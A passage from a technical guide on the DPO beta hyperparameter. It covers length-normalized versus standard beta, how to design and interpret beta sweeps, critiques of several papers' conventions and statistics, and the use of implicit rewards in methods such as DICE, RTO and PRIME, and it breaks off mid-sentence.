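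Converting a length-normalized beta to a standard beta is exact only when the two answers have the same length. Otherwise each answer has its own conversion factor, and the ranking can change. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −20 nats, while the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of −10. In standard DPO, Δ is −10 and the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Per token, the log-ratios are −0.05 and −0.10, so the normalized margin is +0.05 and the ranking is correct. At a normalized β of 5, each nat of log-ratio changes the reward by 0.0125 in the longer answer and 0.05 in the shorter one. No single standard beta reproduces both factors, so using a dataset's average answer length gives only a rough conversion.

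Hugging Face defines the logged rewards as beta times the whole-answer log-ratio, without dividing by length. For two 300-token answers with Δ = 30 nats and β = 5, the log would show a reward margin of 150, while the sigmoid's input in the length-normalized loss is only 0.5. Dividing the logged margin by beta still gives Δ in nats, but the logged margin no longer determines the loss. `rewards/accuracies` also ignores length, so it would count the 400-token example as wrong even though the loss treats it as correct.

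SimPO, a related method, also averages over tokens but has no reference model. In Kruzhilov's notation, its loss is −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and γ is a target margin. SimPO's beta has the same unit as the beta in length-normalized DPO, but it multiplies a different quantity, so dividing it by the answer length does not produce an equivalent DPO beta. If m is 0.1 before training, with β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's loss starts at 1.17 instead of DPO's 0.693.

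In some training code, the same setting can be in either unit. An older version of NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting called `reference_policy_kl_penalty` and a separate switch, `preference_average_log_probs`, for averaging log-probabilities over tokens. Turning the switch on changes the unit of the penalty but not its name or value. Interpreting a reported beta therefore requires knowing the loss type and, for a length-normalized loss, the typical answer length.

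## Running and interpreting a beta sweep

A beta sweep trains the same model several times with different values of beta and compares the resulting policies. Beta changes the unit of the logged rewards and, under SGD, the size of the training steps, so a developer can easily end up measuring something other than what they intended. It helps to write down the question and the expected result before the first run.

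### State the question and predict the direction

If the policy has drifted too far from the reference model, a larger beta should lower the realized KL and the log-ratio margin in nats, provided that the optimizer is AdamW or the developer has rescaled the SGD learning rate. The KL shows whether the drift has decreased, and neither the loss nor the reward margin can replace it.

Beta equals λ/s, so if noisier labels double s while the developer's penalty on drift, λ, stays the same, the developer should halve beta. A pair on which annotators used to split 75 to 25 now splits about 63 to 37, and halving beta leaves the optimal Δ unchanged. With one label per pair, however, it can be reasonable to raise beta instead in order to learn less from untrusted labels, because a smaller beta lets the network keep widening the margins of mislabelled pairs for longer.

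A sweep can't determine which of these applies, since it measures neither λ nor s. If the developer flips some of the labels at random, a sweep can show which beta works best with that known amount of noise. But flipping labels has a different effect from raising s. Flipping 20% of them reduces the log-odds of a 95% preference by 59%, but those of a 60% preference by only about 40%, so no single change in beta compensates for both reductions.

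You can't tell from the theory whether raising or lowering beta will improve the score on a given task. Training barely changes the model when beta is very large, and may change it so much that its answers get worse when beta is very small. To find the best score, the sweep has to cover a wide enough range that the score falls at both ends.

### Why papers disagree about the direction

Research papers contain the same conflicting descriptions of beta as the manuals. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) give the usual description: "Larger β imposes a tighter implicit KL constraint". In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the opposite, that "smaller values yield softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference distribution".

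Sahoo and colleagues are right about the optimum at known label frequencies and about typical AdamW runs, while He and colleagues are right about the first steps under SGD and about the relative influence of pairs early in training under any common optimizer. The betas for individual pairs in *SP²DPO* range from 0.03 to 0.3. At Δ = 0, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with β = 0.03. At Δ = 20 nats, their gradients are 0.0007 and 0.011 respectively, so the pair with the smaller beta has about 14 times the gradient. The paper's gradient formula includes the sigmoid factor that causes this reversal, and the "tighter anchoring" does not hold once the reversal is taken into account.

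Both descriptions can be true of different parts of one sweep, as in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs with SGD.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) describes the effect of beta in two opposite ways. The introduction to the method calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure" and describes beta as "inversely related to the effective strength of staying close to the reference policy", but the discussion suggests that above β ≈ 0.01 the KL-related effect "may dominate and constrain updates". The discussion is the better guide, because Pollanen trained with AdamW at betas of 0.0005 and above, where the factor of beta in front of the gradient should mostly cancel. A run that the paper describes as under high pressure therefore probably moved less from the reference policy than one under low pressure.

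Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, switch conventions for β partway through a derivation. They start from a KL penalty weighted by β, for which the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. But they write the optimum as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\beta r}$ and define the implicit reward as the log-ratio divided by β. Both formulas would be correct if β were the inverse of the KL coefficient. The loss would then contain Δ/β, where Δ is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, but the printed loss contains βΔ. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the reward margin is 0.2 in the printed loss and 20 under the printed reward formula. Training with the printed loss is ordinary DPO, but anyone who scores answers with the printed reward formula at this β gets margins 100 times too large.

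*Pessimism's Paradox* also contains a sign error. It states in a proposition that the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its output is, never rises with beta, but its proof sketch starts from the correct formula for the optimal policy and derives that entropy never falls with beta. The sketch is right if the reference model is uniform, but neither version holds in general. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward favours the second. At some moderate beta, the optimal policy makes them equally likely, which is the highest possible entropy. Raising beta further moves the probabilities back towards 0.9 and 0.1, so entropy falls. In the paper's experiment, the entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three betas.

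The safest way to report the direction of beta's effect is to give measurements, such as "raising beta from 0.03 to 0.1 under AdamW lowered the KL from 12 to 5 nats per answer". Words like "stronger", "tighter" and "pressure" leave the reader to guess which formula the author had in mind.

### Set up the runs

Beta should increase by a constant factor along the grid, because its effects are multiplicative. The values 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 cover a factor of 100 in five runs. He and colleagues tuned their ordinary DPO baseline over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which covers a factor of five and omits the lower part of the range their method allowed for individual pairs. A control with random betas from that range scored below the tuned baseline on all three models, so small betas alone don't explain the method's gains. The obvious run still missing is one with a single global beta of 0.03.

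Sahoo and colleagues tried to derive the grid from the data. For each pair, they took the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model, then divided the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of these differences by the median, which gave betas of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. Dividing by the median makes the middle beta 1 for every dataset, and doubling all the differences would leave the grid unchanged. A grid that does adapt to the data can start from the Δ at which a pair should stop contributing much. With a reward margin of 3 as the cut-off, β = 3/Δ gives 0.1 for a Δ of 30 nats and 0.01 for 300.

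The starting model, before DPO, also belongs in the results table. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) lists it as β = ∞. Without this row, readers can't tell whether a low score at a large beta means that training harmed the model or that the model was already poor at the task.

Under AdamW, every run starts from the same learning rate. Under SGD, the product of beta and the learning rate is the same in every run. Everything else should be identical: the training pairs and their order, the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the reference model, the length at which the trainer truncates answers, and the choice between whole-answer and per-token log-ratios.

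*Pessimism's Paradox* is an example of a beta sweep that also changed a second setting. After DPO, Sahoo and colleagues trained each of the three policies further with reinforcement learning against a learned reward, and measured how far that reward diverged from true accuracy on school mathematics problems. The cumulative gap was 31 at the smallest beta, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the largest, and they conclude that conservative DPO training makes later reward hacking worse. But the KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage was also proportional to beta, so the runs differed in both stages. They also report the perfect rank correlation between beta and the gap as significant at p < 0.05. Three runs can't reach that level, because three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

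Each beta needs several seeds because scores at neighbouring betas often differ no more than scores from repeated runs at the same beta. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the mean scores of two betas with n seeds each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With three seeds that is 0.82σ, so a difference smaller than about 1.6σ could easily be chance.

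Picking the best of several betas inflates its score. If five betas are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score will be on average 1.16σ above their true mean. Retraining with the chosen beta on new seeds, and evaluating on prompts not used to choose it, gives a less biased estimate.

### Record several checkpoints

At each of five or more points in training, the developer should record the mean and median Δ on held-out pairs, the realized KL, the task scores and the average answer length. Estimating the KL requires sampling new answers from the policy at a temperature of 1. The task evaluations can use the deployed model's sampling temperature.

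Answer length matters because KL per token and KL per answer can rank two policies differently. A policy with 0.02 nats per token and 400-token answers has drifted 8 nats per answer, while one with 0.03 nats per token and 200-token answers has drifted 6. In Liu and colleagues' runs, smaller betas generally led to longer answers. At β = 0.01, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave answers 75% longer than before DPO and assigned a much lower probability to the token that ends an answer.

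Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe a second measure of drift that needs no sampling. If the reference model has been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, those answers resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio on held-out preferred answers is then roughly −KL(reference ‖ policy), which reverses the order of the KL(policy ‖ reference) in the DPO objective. In a standard training log, this average log-ratio is `rewards/chosen` divided by beta. The approximation is poor if another model wrote the preferred answers, as is common in public datasets.

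### Compare at equal beta and at equal KL

Comparing runs that share the same beta but differ in something else, such as the seed, checkpoint, dataset or model size, shows what that value of beta does in a particular training setup. Comparing different betas after the same number of steps shows which beta to use with that setup, but not why it works best.

Comparing at equal KL means taking checkpoints from runs with different betas that have drifted equally far, and then comparing their task scores. This tests whether beta does anything besides controlling the distance. In this invented example, the developer saved four checkpoints from two runs and measured the win rate against a fixed opponent:

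| Step | KL, β = 0.03 | Win rate, β = 0.03 | KL, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 54% | 4 | 52% |
| 500 | 12 | 57% | 6 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 51% | 9 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 44% | 12 | 57% |

At the last checkpoint, the run with β = 0.1 has a win rate 13 points higher than the run with the smaller beta. At equal KL, the two runs have the same win rate, 54% at 6 nats and 57% at 12. The larger beta is the better choice if training must run for 2,000 steps, but stopping the smaller-beta run at step 500 gives an equally good policy for a quarter of the computation. If the win rates had differed at equal KL, beta would have changed which policy training found at that KL.

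Because KL results from training rather than being set directly, checkpoints matched on KL differ in training steps and learning-rate decay as well as in beta. Two policies with the same KL, say 12 nats, can also have changed in different ways, for example one toward longer answers and the other toward more accurate ones. A difference in score at equal KL is therefore a reason to look at the answers, but it doesn't by itself establish that beta is the cause.

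### The sweep in the original DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO by training GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. They trained with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, evaluated each policy every 100 steps, and plotted average reward against KL per answer for all runs and checkpoints. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward.

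This design suits a comparison between algorithms because it shows how much reward each one can get for a given amount of drift. It shows little about beta, because a point at a given KL could be an early checkpoint at β = 0.05 or a late one at β = 1, and readers can't tell which unless the plot links each point to its run. In addition, the classifier always preferred the answer with the higher score, however small the difference, so the label frequencies carried no information about the size of the reward. As with any unanimous labels, the final KL then depends on when training stops.

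In a summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues did not meaningfully tune beta, yet DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while PPO won 57%. They note that this may underestimate DPO's performance. They also saw a slight decline late in training on a dialogue task and asked whether it was over-optimization, where the policy keeps fitting its training signal while its answers get worse.

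### Over-optimization in direct alignment

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied that question with a much larger sweep. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven betas and three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge loss). Each run lasted one epoch, with four intermediate checkpoints, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

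The win rate rose with KL and then fell. In runs with small betas, it typically peaked after a quarter of the epoch and declined while the KL kept growing. Someone who evaluated only the final checkpoints would therefore underrate the small betas, which may have produced good policies early in training.

A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the win rates well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and two fitted constants a and b, it is

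$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

which has a single peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. (The paper writes b as β, but the constant has nothing to do with DPO's beta.) The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL itself. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump as a function of distance more than they support this particular equation.

At the same betas, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and began to over-optimize almost at once. A beta that works well for a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a large one. KL is a better quantity than beta for comparing models of different sizes, although the best KL can also change with size. IPO generally produced lower KLs than DPO at the same beta.

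Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward worked as a low-compute way to choose a checkpoint, because neither was closely related to the win rate. Comparing losses across betas would by itself obscure any relationship between loss and win rate, but it can't explain the result for accuracy.

Answer length partly explained the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues regressed the log-ratio of generated answers on their length and found that length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs with tighter KL budgets. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimization.

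### How the reference model moves the best beta

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback for three epochs. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. "Degenerate" marks runs whose output had broken down.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (before DPO) | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
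| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not run | not run | degenerate |

They conclude that the best beta is well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used, and that going slightly too low quickly ruins the model. The second claim is solid, because the scores of the ruined models fall by much more than a point or two. The exact location of the best beta is less certain. The benchmark has 804 prompts, so a win rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if each comparison is treated as an independent win or loss. The difference between Mistral's scores at betas of 0.02 and 0.01 is therefore not meaningful. For Qwen2, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the best score is only 0.7 points above the average of the five intact runs. If all five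 settings were equally good, the expected gap from chance alone would be larger than that. The uncertainty in the differences may be smaller than these standard errors imply because all the runs answered the same prompts, but variation between seeds would add to it.

The table also mixes the effect of beta with that of training length. Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, so the policies in different rows may have trained for different numbers of steps. The checkpoint with the lowest loss also may not produce the best answers.

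Their ranking measurements support the same point. When β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.005 for Mistral, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability rose from 49.5% to 70.4%. Implicit reward accuracy also rose, from 71.8% to 76.6%. Yet the run at 0.005 had the lowest win rate of the five. Liu and colleagues say that beta correlates positively with the policy's ranking accuracy, but their numbers show a negative correlation, and the rest of their explanation is consistent with the numbers.

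The most useful result for planning a sweep is that the best beta can change with the reference model. When a stronger Mistral model served as the reference for the weaker one, the best beta was 1.0, with a win rate of 20.25%, compared with 17.18% at β = 0.01. The best beta was also 1.0 for Tülu 2 with Llama 3 70B as the reference. Using the DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference for a fresh run also moved the best beta from 0.01 to 1.0, although the scores in that sweep differed by less than two points.

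The likely reason is that a large beta keeps the policy's preferences close to those of the reference model, which is now stronger than the starting model. The stronger Mistral model scores 20.55% by itself, almost the same as the policy trained to resemble it at β = 1.0. A strong reference is not enough on its own, since Tülu 2 broke down at β = 0.1 and below with the stronger Mistral model as its reference. A recommended beta therefore applies to a particular pair of starting model and reference, and a developer who changes either needs a new sweep.

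### A sweep with a margin of unknown unit

Pollanen ran the densest of these sweeps, with 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1 on the base versions of Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run used AdamW, LoRA and a learning rate of 0.00005, and lasted 200 steps of four pairs each. Fourteen short test items, called probes, measured logic, arithmetic, formatting, resistance to false claims and handling of negation. A probe's score is the log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score counts as correct.

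Pollanen found that Mistral's average logic score turned positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, and that the "DPO preference margin" can move in the opposite direction to ability. For LLaMA-2-7B, its correlation with the logic score was −0.91. Pollanen compares the sharp changes to phase transitions and warns against choosing a checkpoint by its margin.

The paper defines the margin only as "the optimized proxy" and gives no formula, so it could be βΔ or Δ. The difference is large:

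| β | Published margin, Mistral | Δ if the margin is βΔ (nats) | βΔ if the margin is Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | 0.0007 |
| 0.002 | 3.8 | 1,900 | 0.008 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | 0.058 |
| 0.009 | 5.0 | 556 | 0.045 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | 0.83 |

Suppose the margin contains beta, as the standard `rewards/margins` log does. The published margin dips in the middle of the sweep, which Pollanen presents as a sign that choosing by margin would reject the best region for logic. In nats the dip disappears, and Δ falls at every step from β = 0.001 to β = 0.1. The correlations for Mistral change sign as well. Dividing each published margin by its beta and recalculating gives:

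| Mistral probes | Correlation with published margin | Correlation with margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.27 | −0.61 |
| Format | −0.70 | +0.65 |
| Negation | −0.64 | +0.58 |

The paper's tables list margins by beta only for Mistral, so the same calculation isn't possible for LLaMA's −0.91. In a made-up example where the published margins at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 were 2, 5 and 8 and the logic scores were −0.90, −0.95 and −1.00, the correlation would be exactly −1 before dividing the margins by beta and +0.95 after. The warning against choosing by the logged margin would still hold, but because beta inflates the margin rather than because learning preferences damages reasoning.

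If the margin is Δ, −0.91 does mean that LLaMA's logic scores were lower in runs that separated the training answers further, but the Mistral results are hard to explain. For the eleven betas up to 0.02, βΔ would be at most 0.1, so the sigmoid factor at the average margin would stay between 0.475 and 0.5. AdamW cancels most of the remaining dependence on beta, so these runs should have taken almost identical steps and ended with similar margins, but the published margins range from 1.4 to 7.3.

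This makes it more likely that the published margin includes β. But the policy would then be badly distorted, with a Δ of 2,800 nats after 200 steps, and Mistral's arithmetic scores hardly changed across the sweep. The logged loss would show whether the margin is Δ or βΔ. At β = 0.01, the published margin is 5.3. If that is Δ, the average loss on the same pairs must be at least 0.667, whereas a βΔ of 5.3 would allow an average loss as low as 0.005.

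The unit of Δ also affects how to read the result at the smallest beta. Pollanen describes Mistral as starting with good formatting (a score of +4.44 at β = 0.0005) that erodes as beta rises. If Δ was 1.4 nats at that beta, the model had hardly changed and the description is fair. But if Δ was 2,800 nats, it was one of the two policies that moved furthest from the base model. Probe scores for the untrained model would show which end of the sweep is the starting point.

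Pollanen also measured training roughness, the average change in the margin from one step to the next, and found that it fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009. If the margin includes the factor of beta, dividing by beta to convert to nats makes the fall 44%, so the drop appears in either unit. The beta at which roughness peaks might depend on the unit, because dividing by beta raises the values at small betas the most.

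Several findings use only the probe scores and don't depend on the margin's unit. Mistral's average logic score was between −0.65 and −0.33 at the four smallest betas, close to zero from 0.008 to 0.02, and about −0.4 at the two largest. With five seeds at β = 0.006, the standard deviation was 0.13, so this broad rise and fall is probably real. The sharp changes between neighboring betas are much less certain. The scores from β = 0.008 to 0.015 were +0.16, −0.06, +0.04, +0.15 and −0.04, which is about the variation that differences between seeds would produce. Pollanen acknowledges that the signs at 0.009 and 0.015 can flip from one seed to another.

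The change of sign also means less than it seems to because it doesn't match the number of correct answers. The logic score averages three probes. One was correct at every beta, one was never correct, and one was correct only at β = 0.001. The model therefore got two out of three right at β = 0.001, where the average was lowest, and only one out of three throughout the band where the average was positive. Pollanen also reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02 while logic scores were "strongly negative", but the published logic score at that beta is −0.02.

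The test of path dependence doesn't use the margin either. It compared runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps with runs trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second (p = 0.032, paired t-test), and the formatting scores were −0.76 and −1.02 (p = 0.021). Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high beta causes losses that persist after beta is lowered.

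The second group also trained for twice as long, and the extra 200 steps could have caused the whole difference. The experiment lacked a third group trained at β = 0.01 for all 400 steps. If that group scored like the first, the earlier beta would be the likely cause, and if it scored like the second, the extra steps would be. The experiment does show that a single seed can be misleading. In the main sweep, the single run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 for resistance to false claims, while the five runs with the same beta and number of steps averaged −0.75.

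### Finding the cause of an unexpected pattern

Most surprising results in a beta sweep have at least two plausible causes, and one or two more runs can usually tell them apart. Some of these runs require no training.

| Observed pattern | Possible causes | Run or measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| KL falls when beta falls | SGD steps shrank with beta; under AdamW, the constant ε shortened the steps | Repeat the smaller beta with a rescaled SGD learning rate, or with a tenfold smaller ε under AdamW |
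| KL is nearly the same at every beta | Margins are still too small for the sigmoid to matter; the grid is too narrow | Train the smallest and largest betas several times longer, then widen the grid |
| Reward margin rises with beta but task scores do not | Beta changed the unit; the policy fits the pairs better without writing better answers | Divide by beta. If Δ still rises, compare generated answers at several checkpoints |
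| Task score peaks at an intermediate beta | Small betas over-optimized and large ones learned too little; the peak is chance | Compare checkpoints at equal KL, train the large-beta run longer, and repeat the best beta with new seeds |
| One beta scores very differently from its neighbours | Differences between seeds; a real narrow effect | Run five new seeds at that beta and at both neighbours |
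| Output breaks down at a small beta | The learning rate is too high; training ran too long; beta itself is too small | Check earlier checkpoints, then repeat at half the learning rate and compare at equal KL |
| Best beta differs between datasets | Number of steps; answer length; annotator agreement | Train on equal numbers of pairs with similar lengths. If the difference remains, collect repeated labels on a sample |
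| Best beta rises with a new reference model | The new reference is better than the starting model; differences between seeds | Score the new reference by itself, then repeat the old and new best betas with several seeds |
| Lowering beta partway through gives a worse model | Lasting effect of the earlier beta; more total training | Train at the final beta alone for the same total number of steps |

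## Using the implicit reward as a score outside training

After DPO training, a developer can use the implicit reward to choose among candidate answers, label new preference pairs or train another model. The beta in this score can differ from the beta used in training. Its value matters only if the next step uses the size of the scores and not just their order.

### When only the order matters

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt and a scorer picks one. The scoring beta doesn't affect which answer is picked, because multiplying every log-ratio by the same positive number doesn't change their order. For the same reason, it doesn't affect which answer in a pair is labelled better, or accuracy on a reward benchmark.

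Benchmarks can still score ties differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer. A policy identical to its reference model gives every response a reward of zero, so its accuracy is 50% under that definition and 0% in TRL's logs.

The training beta does affect the order of responses, because it shaped the policy. Liu and colleagues' Mistral policy had higher implicit reward accuracy when trained at β = 0.005 than at β = 0.1. Rescoring the 0.1 policy with a beta of 0.005 would not have closed the gap.

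*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used implicit rewards in this way to select solutions to mathematics problems. It trained scorers on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, using several losses, and found that leaving the reference model out of the score did not reduce accuracy on the models and tasks it tested. Only the worst scorer, trained with a loss called KTO, also became better at writing solutions.

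The same paper also tested weighted best-of-n, which usually means adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final result and choosing the result with the highest total. Suppose two solutions reach "12" with log-ratios of −2 nats each, and one reaches "15" with a log-ratio of 5 nats. The totals are −4β and 5β, so "15" wins at every beta. If the developer first turns each score into a probability with a sigmoid, beta can change the winner. At β = 0.1, "12" wins with a total of 0.90 against 0.62, but at β = 1, "15" wins with 0.99 against 0.24. Even without the sigmoid, the result depends on the undetermined constant for the prompt. Adding 10 nats to every log-ratio makes the totals 16β and 15β, so "12" wins.

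### When the size of the score matters

| Use of the implicit reward | Effect of changing the scoring beta |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection, pair labelling, benchmark accuracy | None |
| Predicting how often annotators prefer an answer | Moves predictions towards or away from 50% |
| Keeping only pairs above a reward margin | Changes which pairs remain |
| Averaging the rewards of two models | Changes their relative weight, unless both betas change by the same factor |
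| Adding a length penalty or another reward | Changes the weight of the implicit reward against the other term |

Probabilities of whole rankings are as sensitive to beta as those of single comparisons. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* computes them with the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top, choosing each answer from those that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For three answers with log-ratios of 10, 5 and 0 nats, the most likely ranking is the same at every beta, but its probability rises from 32% at β = 0.1 to 85% at β = 0.5.

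A filter that keeps pairs with a reward margin above 1 requires a Δ above 10 nats at β = 0.1 and above 100 nats at β = 0.01. Applying one threshold to single answers from different prompts is worse, because each prompt has its own unknown constant, which no choice of β removes.

Dropping beta doesn't solve the problem either when two reward models are averaged. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the policy trained at β = 0.3 had much larger reward margins than the one trained at β = 0.0025, but much smaller log-ratio margins. An average of their rewards would mostly reflect the β = 0.3 policy, and an average of their log-ratios would mostly reflect the β = 0.0025 policy.

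### DICE: subtracting a length penalty

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use a DPO-trained policy to label its own training data. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores them with the implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new preference pair for another round of DPO, which starts from the current policy and also uses it as the reference model.

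The plain implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha|y|$$

Here |y| is the answer's length in characters. Dividing the formula by β does not change the order of the answers, so the labels depend only on the ratio α/β, the number of nats an answer must gain to offset each extra character.

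In an invented example, α is 0.02. Answer A has 1,800 characters and a log-ratio of 150 nats, and answer B has 800 characters and a log-ratio of 50 nats.

| Scoring β | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, with penalty | B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 | −21 | −11 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 39 | 9 |

Without the penalty, A ranks first at both betas. With the penalty, B ranks first at β = 0.1 and A ranks first at β = 0.5. The order changes at β = 0.02 × 1,000/100 = 0.2, where A's extra reward equals its extra penalty. A developer who moves from β = 0.1 to β = 0.5 must also multiply α by five to keep the ranking of every pair the same.

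DICE sets α automatically by searching for the value that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. In the first round with Zephyr 7B, the search gave α = 0.023 and a difference of −21 characters. Doubling the scoring beta and rerunning the search doubles α and leaves the labels unchanged.

Copying α = 0.023 into another project would lose this protection. The value corresponds to 0.23 nats per character at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 0.01, the two betas that Chen, Liu and colleagues tried for training. It can also go out of date within one project, because each round of DICE replaces the reference model, which changes the size of the log-ratios. The algorithm refits α in every round.

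An ablation of α used only pairs generated in the first round and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

Zephyr's length-controlled win rate before DICE was 12.69%. Doubling α from 0.023 produces the same labels as halving the scoring beta and keeping α at 0.023, so halving the scoring beta would have removed most of the improvement. The pattern was similar when half the pairs came from the original preference dataset, with length-controlled win rates of 15.92%, 19.03% and 14.91%.

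With this mixture, a second round raised Zephyr's win rate to 20.71%, but a third lowered it to 14.02%. Fitting α in each round corrects the length imbalance but leaves the scorer's other errors in the labels.

### Reinforced Token Optimization: a reward beside a separate KL weight

PPO uses the size of a reward as well as its sign. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, put an implicit reward beside PPO's own KL penalty in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a DPO model, then use its log-ratio on each token as a reward for PPO. For token $y_h$, the reward is

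$$r_h = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}$$

where π is the policy that PPO is training. The last token also receives β₃ times the score of an ordinary reward model for the whole answer.

β₁ sets the scale of the DPO reward, β₂ is the KL coefficient and β₃ weights the ordinary reward. In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO model at β = 0.1 but set β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.01 and β₃ = 1. They note that fixing β₃ at 1 loses no generality because only the ratios between the coefficients matter.

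Summing the token rewards and solving for the optimal policy, as in the derivation of DPO, shows what the ratios do. For any two answers to the same prompt,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{RTO}} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{dpo}} + \frac{\beta_3}{\beta_2}\,(r_1-r_2)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary rewards. If β₁ equalled β₂ and there were no ordinary reward, the optimum would be the DPO model itself. At the published settings the first ratio is 5, so a DPO margin of 20 nats contributes 100 nats to the target. An ordinary reward difference of 1 also contributes 100. These are the weights in the formula, and the reward normalization in the PPO code can change them in practice. In a separate summarization experiment, β₁ was 0.1 and β₂ was 0.05, a ratio of 2.

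Zhong and colleagues advise keeping β₁ small so that the DPO reward does not dominate, but they did not sweep it. They did vary where the reward is paid. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies based on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward only | 19.47% |
| DPO reward paid at the last token | 21.09% |
| DPO reward paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77% |
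| DPO reward paid at every token (RTO) | 27.00% |
| As RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.52% |

In the last variant, the DPO rewards for each complete answer add up to zero, so β₁ does not affect which policy is optimal, only how PPO distributes credit among tokens during training. The result was almost the same as RTO's, so most of the gain came from immediate feedback on each token rather than from the DPO model's total score. Here, the location of the reward seems to matter more than the scale of its sum, but without a sweep it is unclear how much β₁ could change before training suffered.

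### PRIME: adding process rewards to correct-or-incorrect outcomes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, apply a similar token reward to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final result. Their method, PRIME, trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ as a scorer alongside the policy. The scorer's reward for a whole answer is $r_\phi(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, and its training loss is

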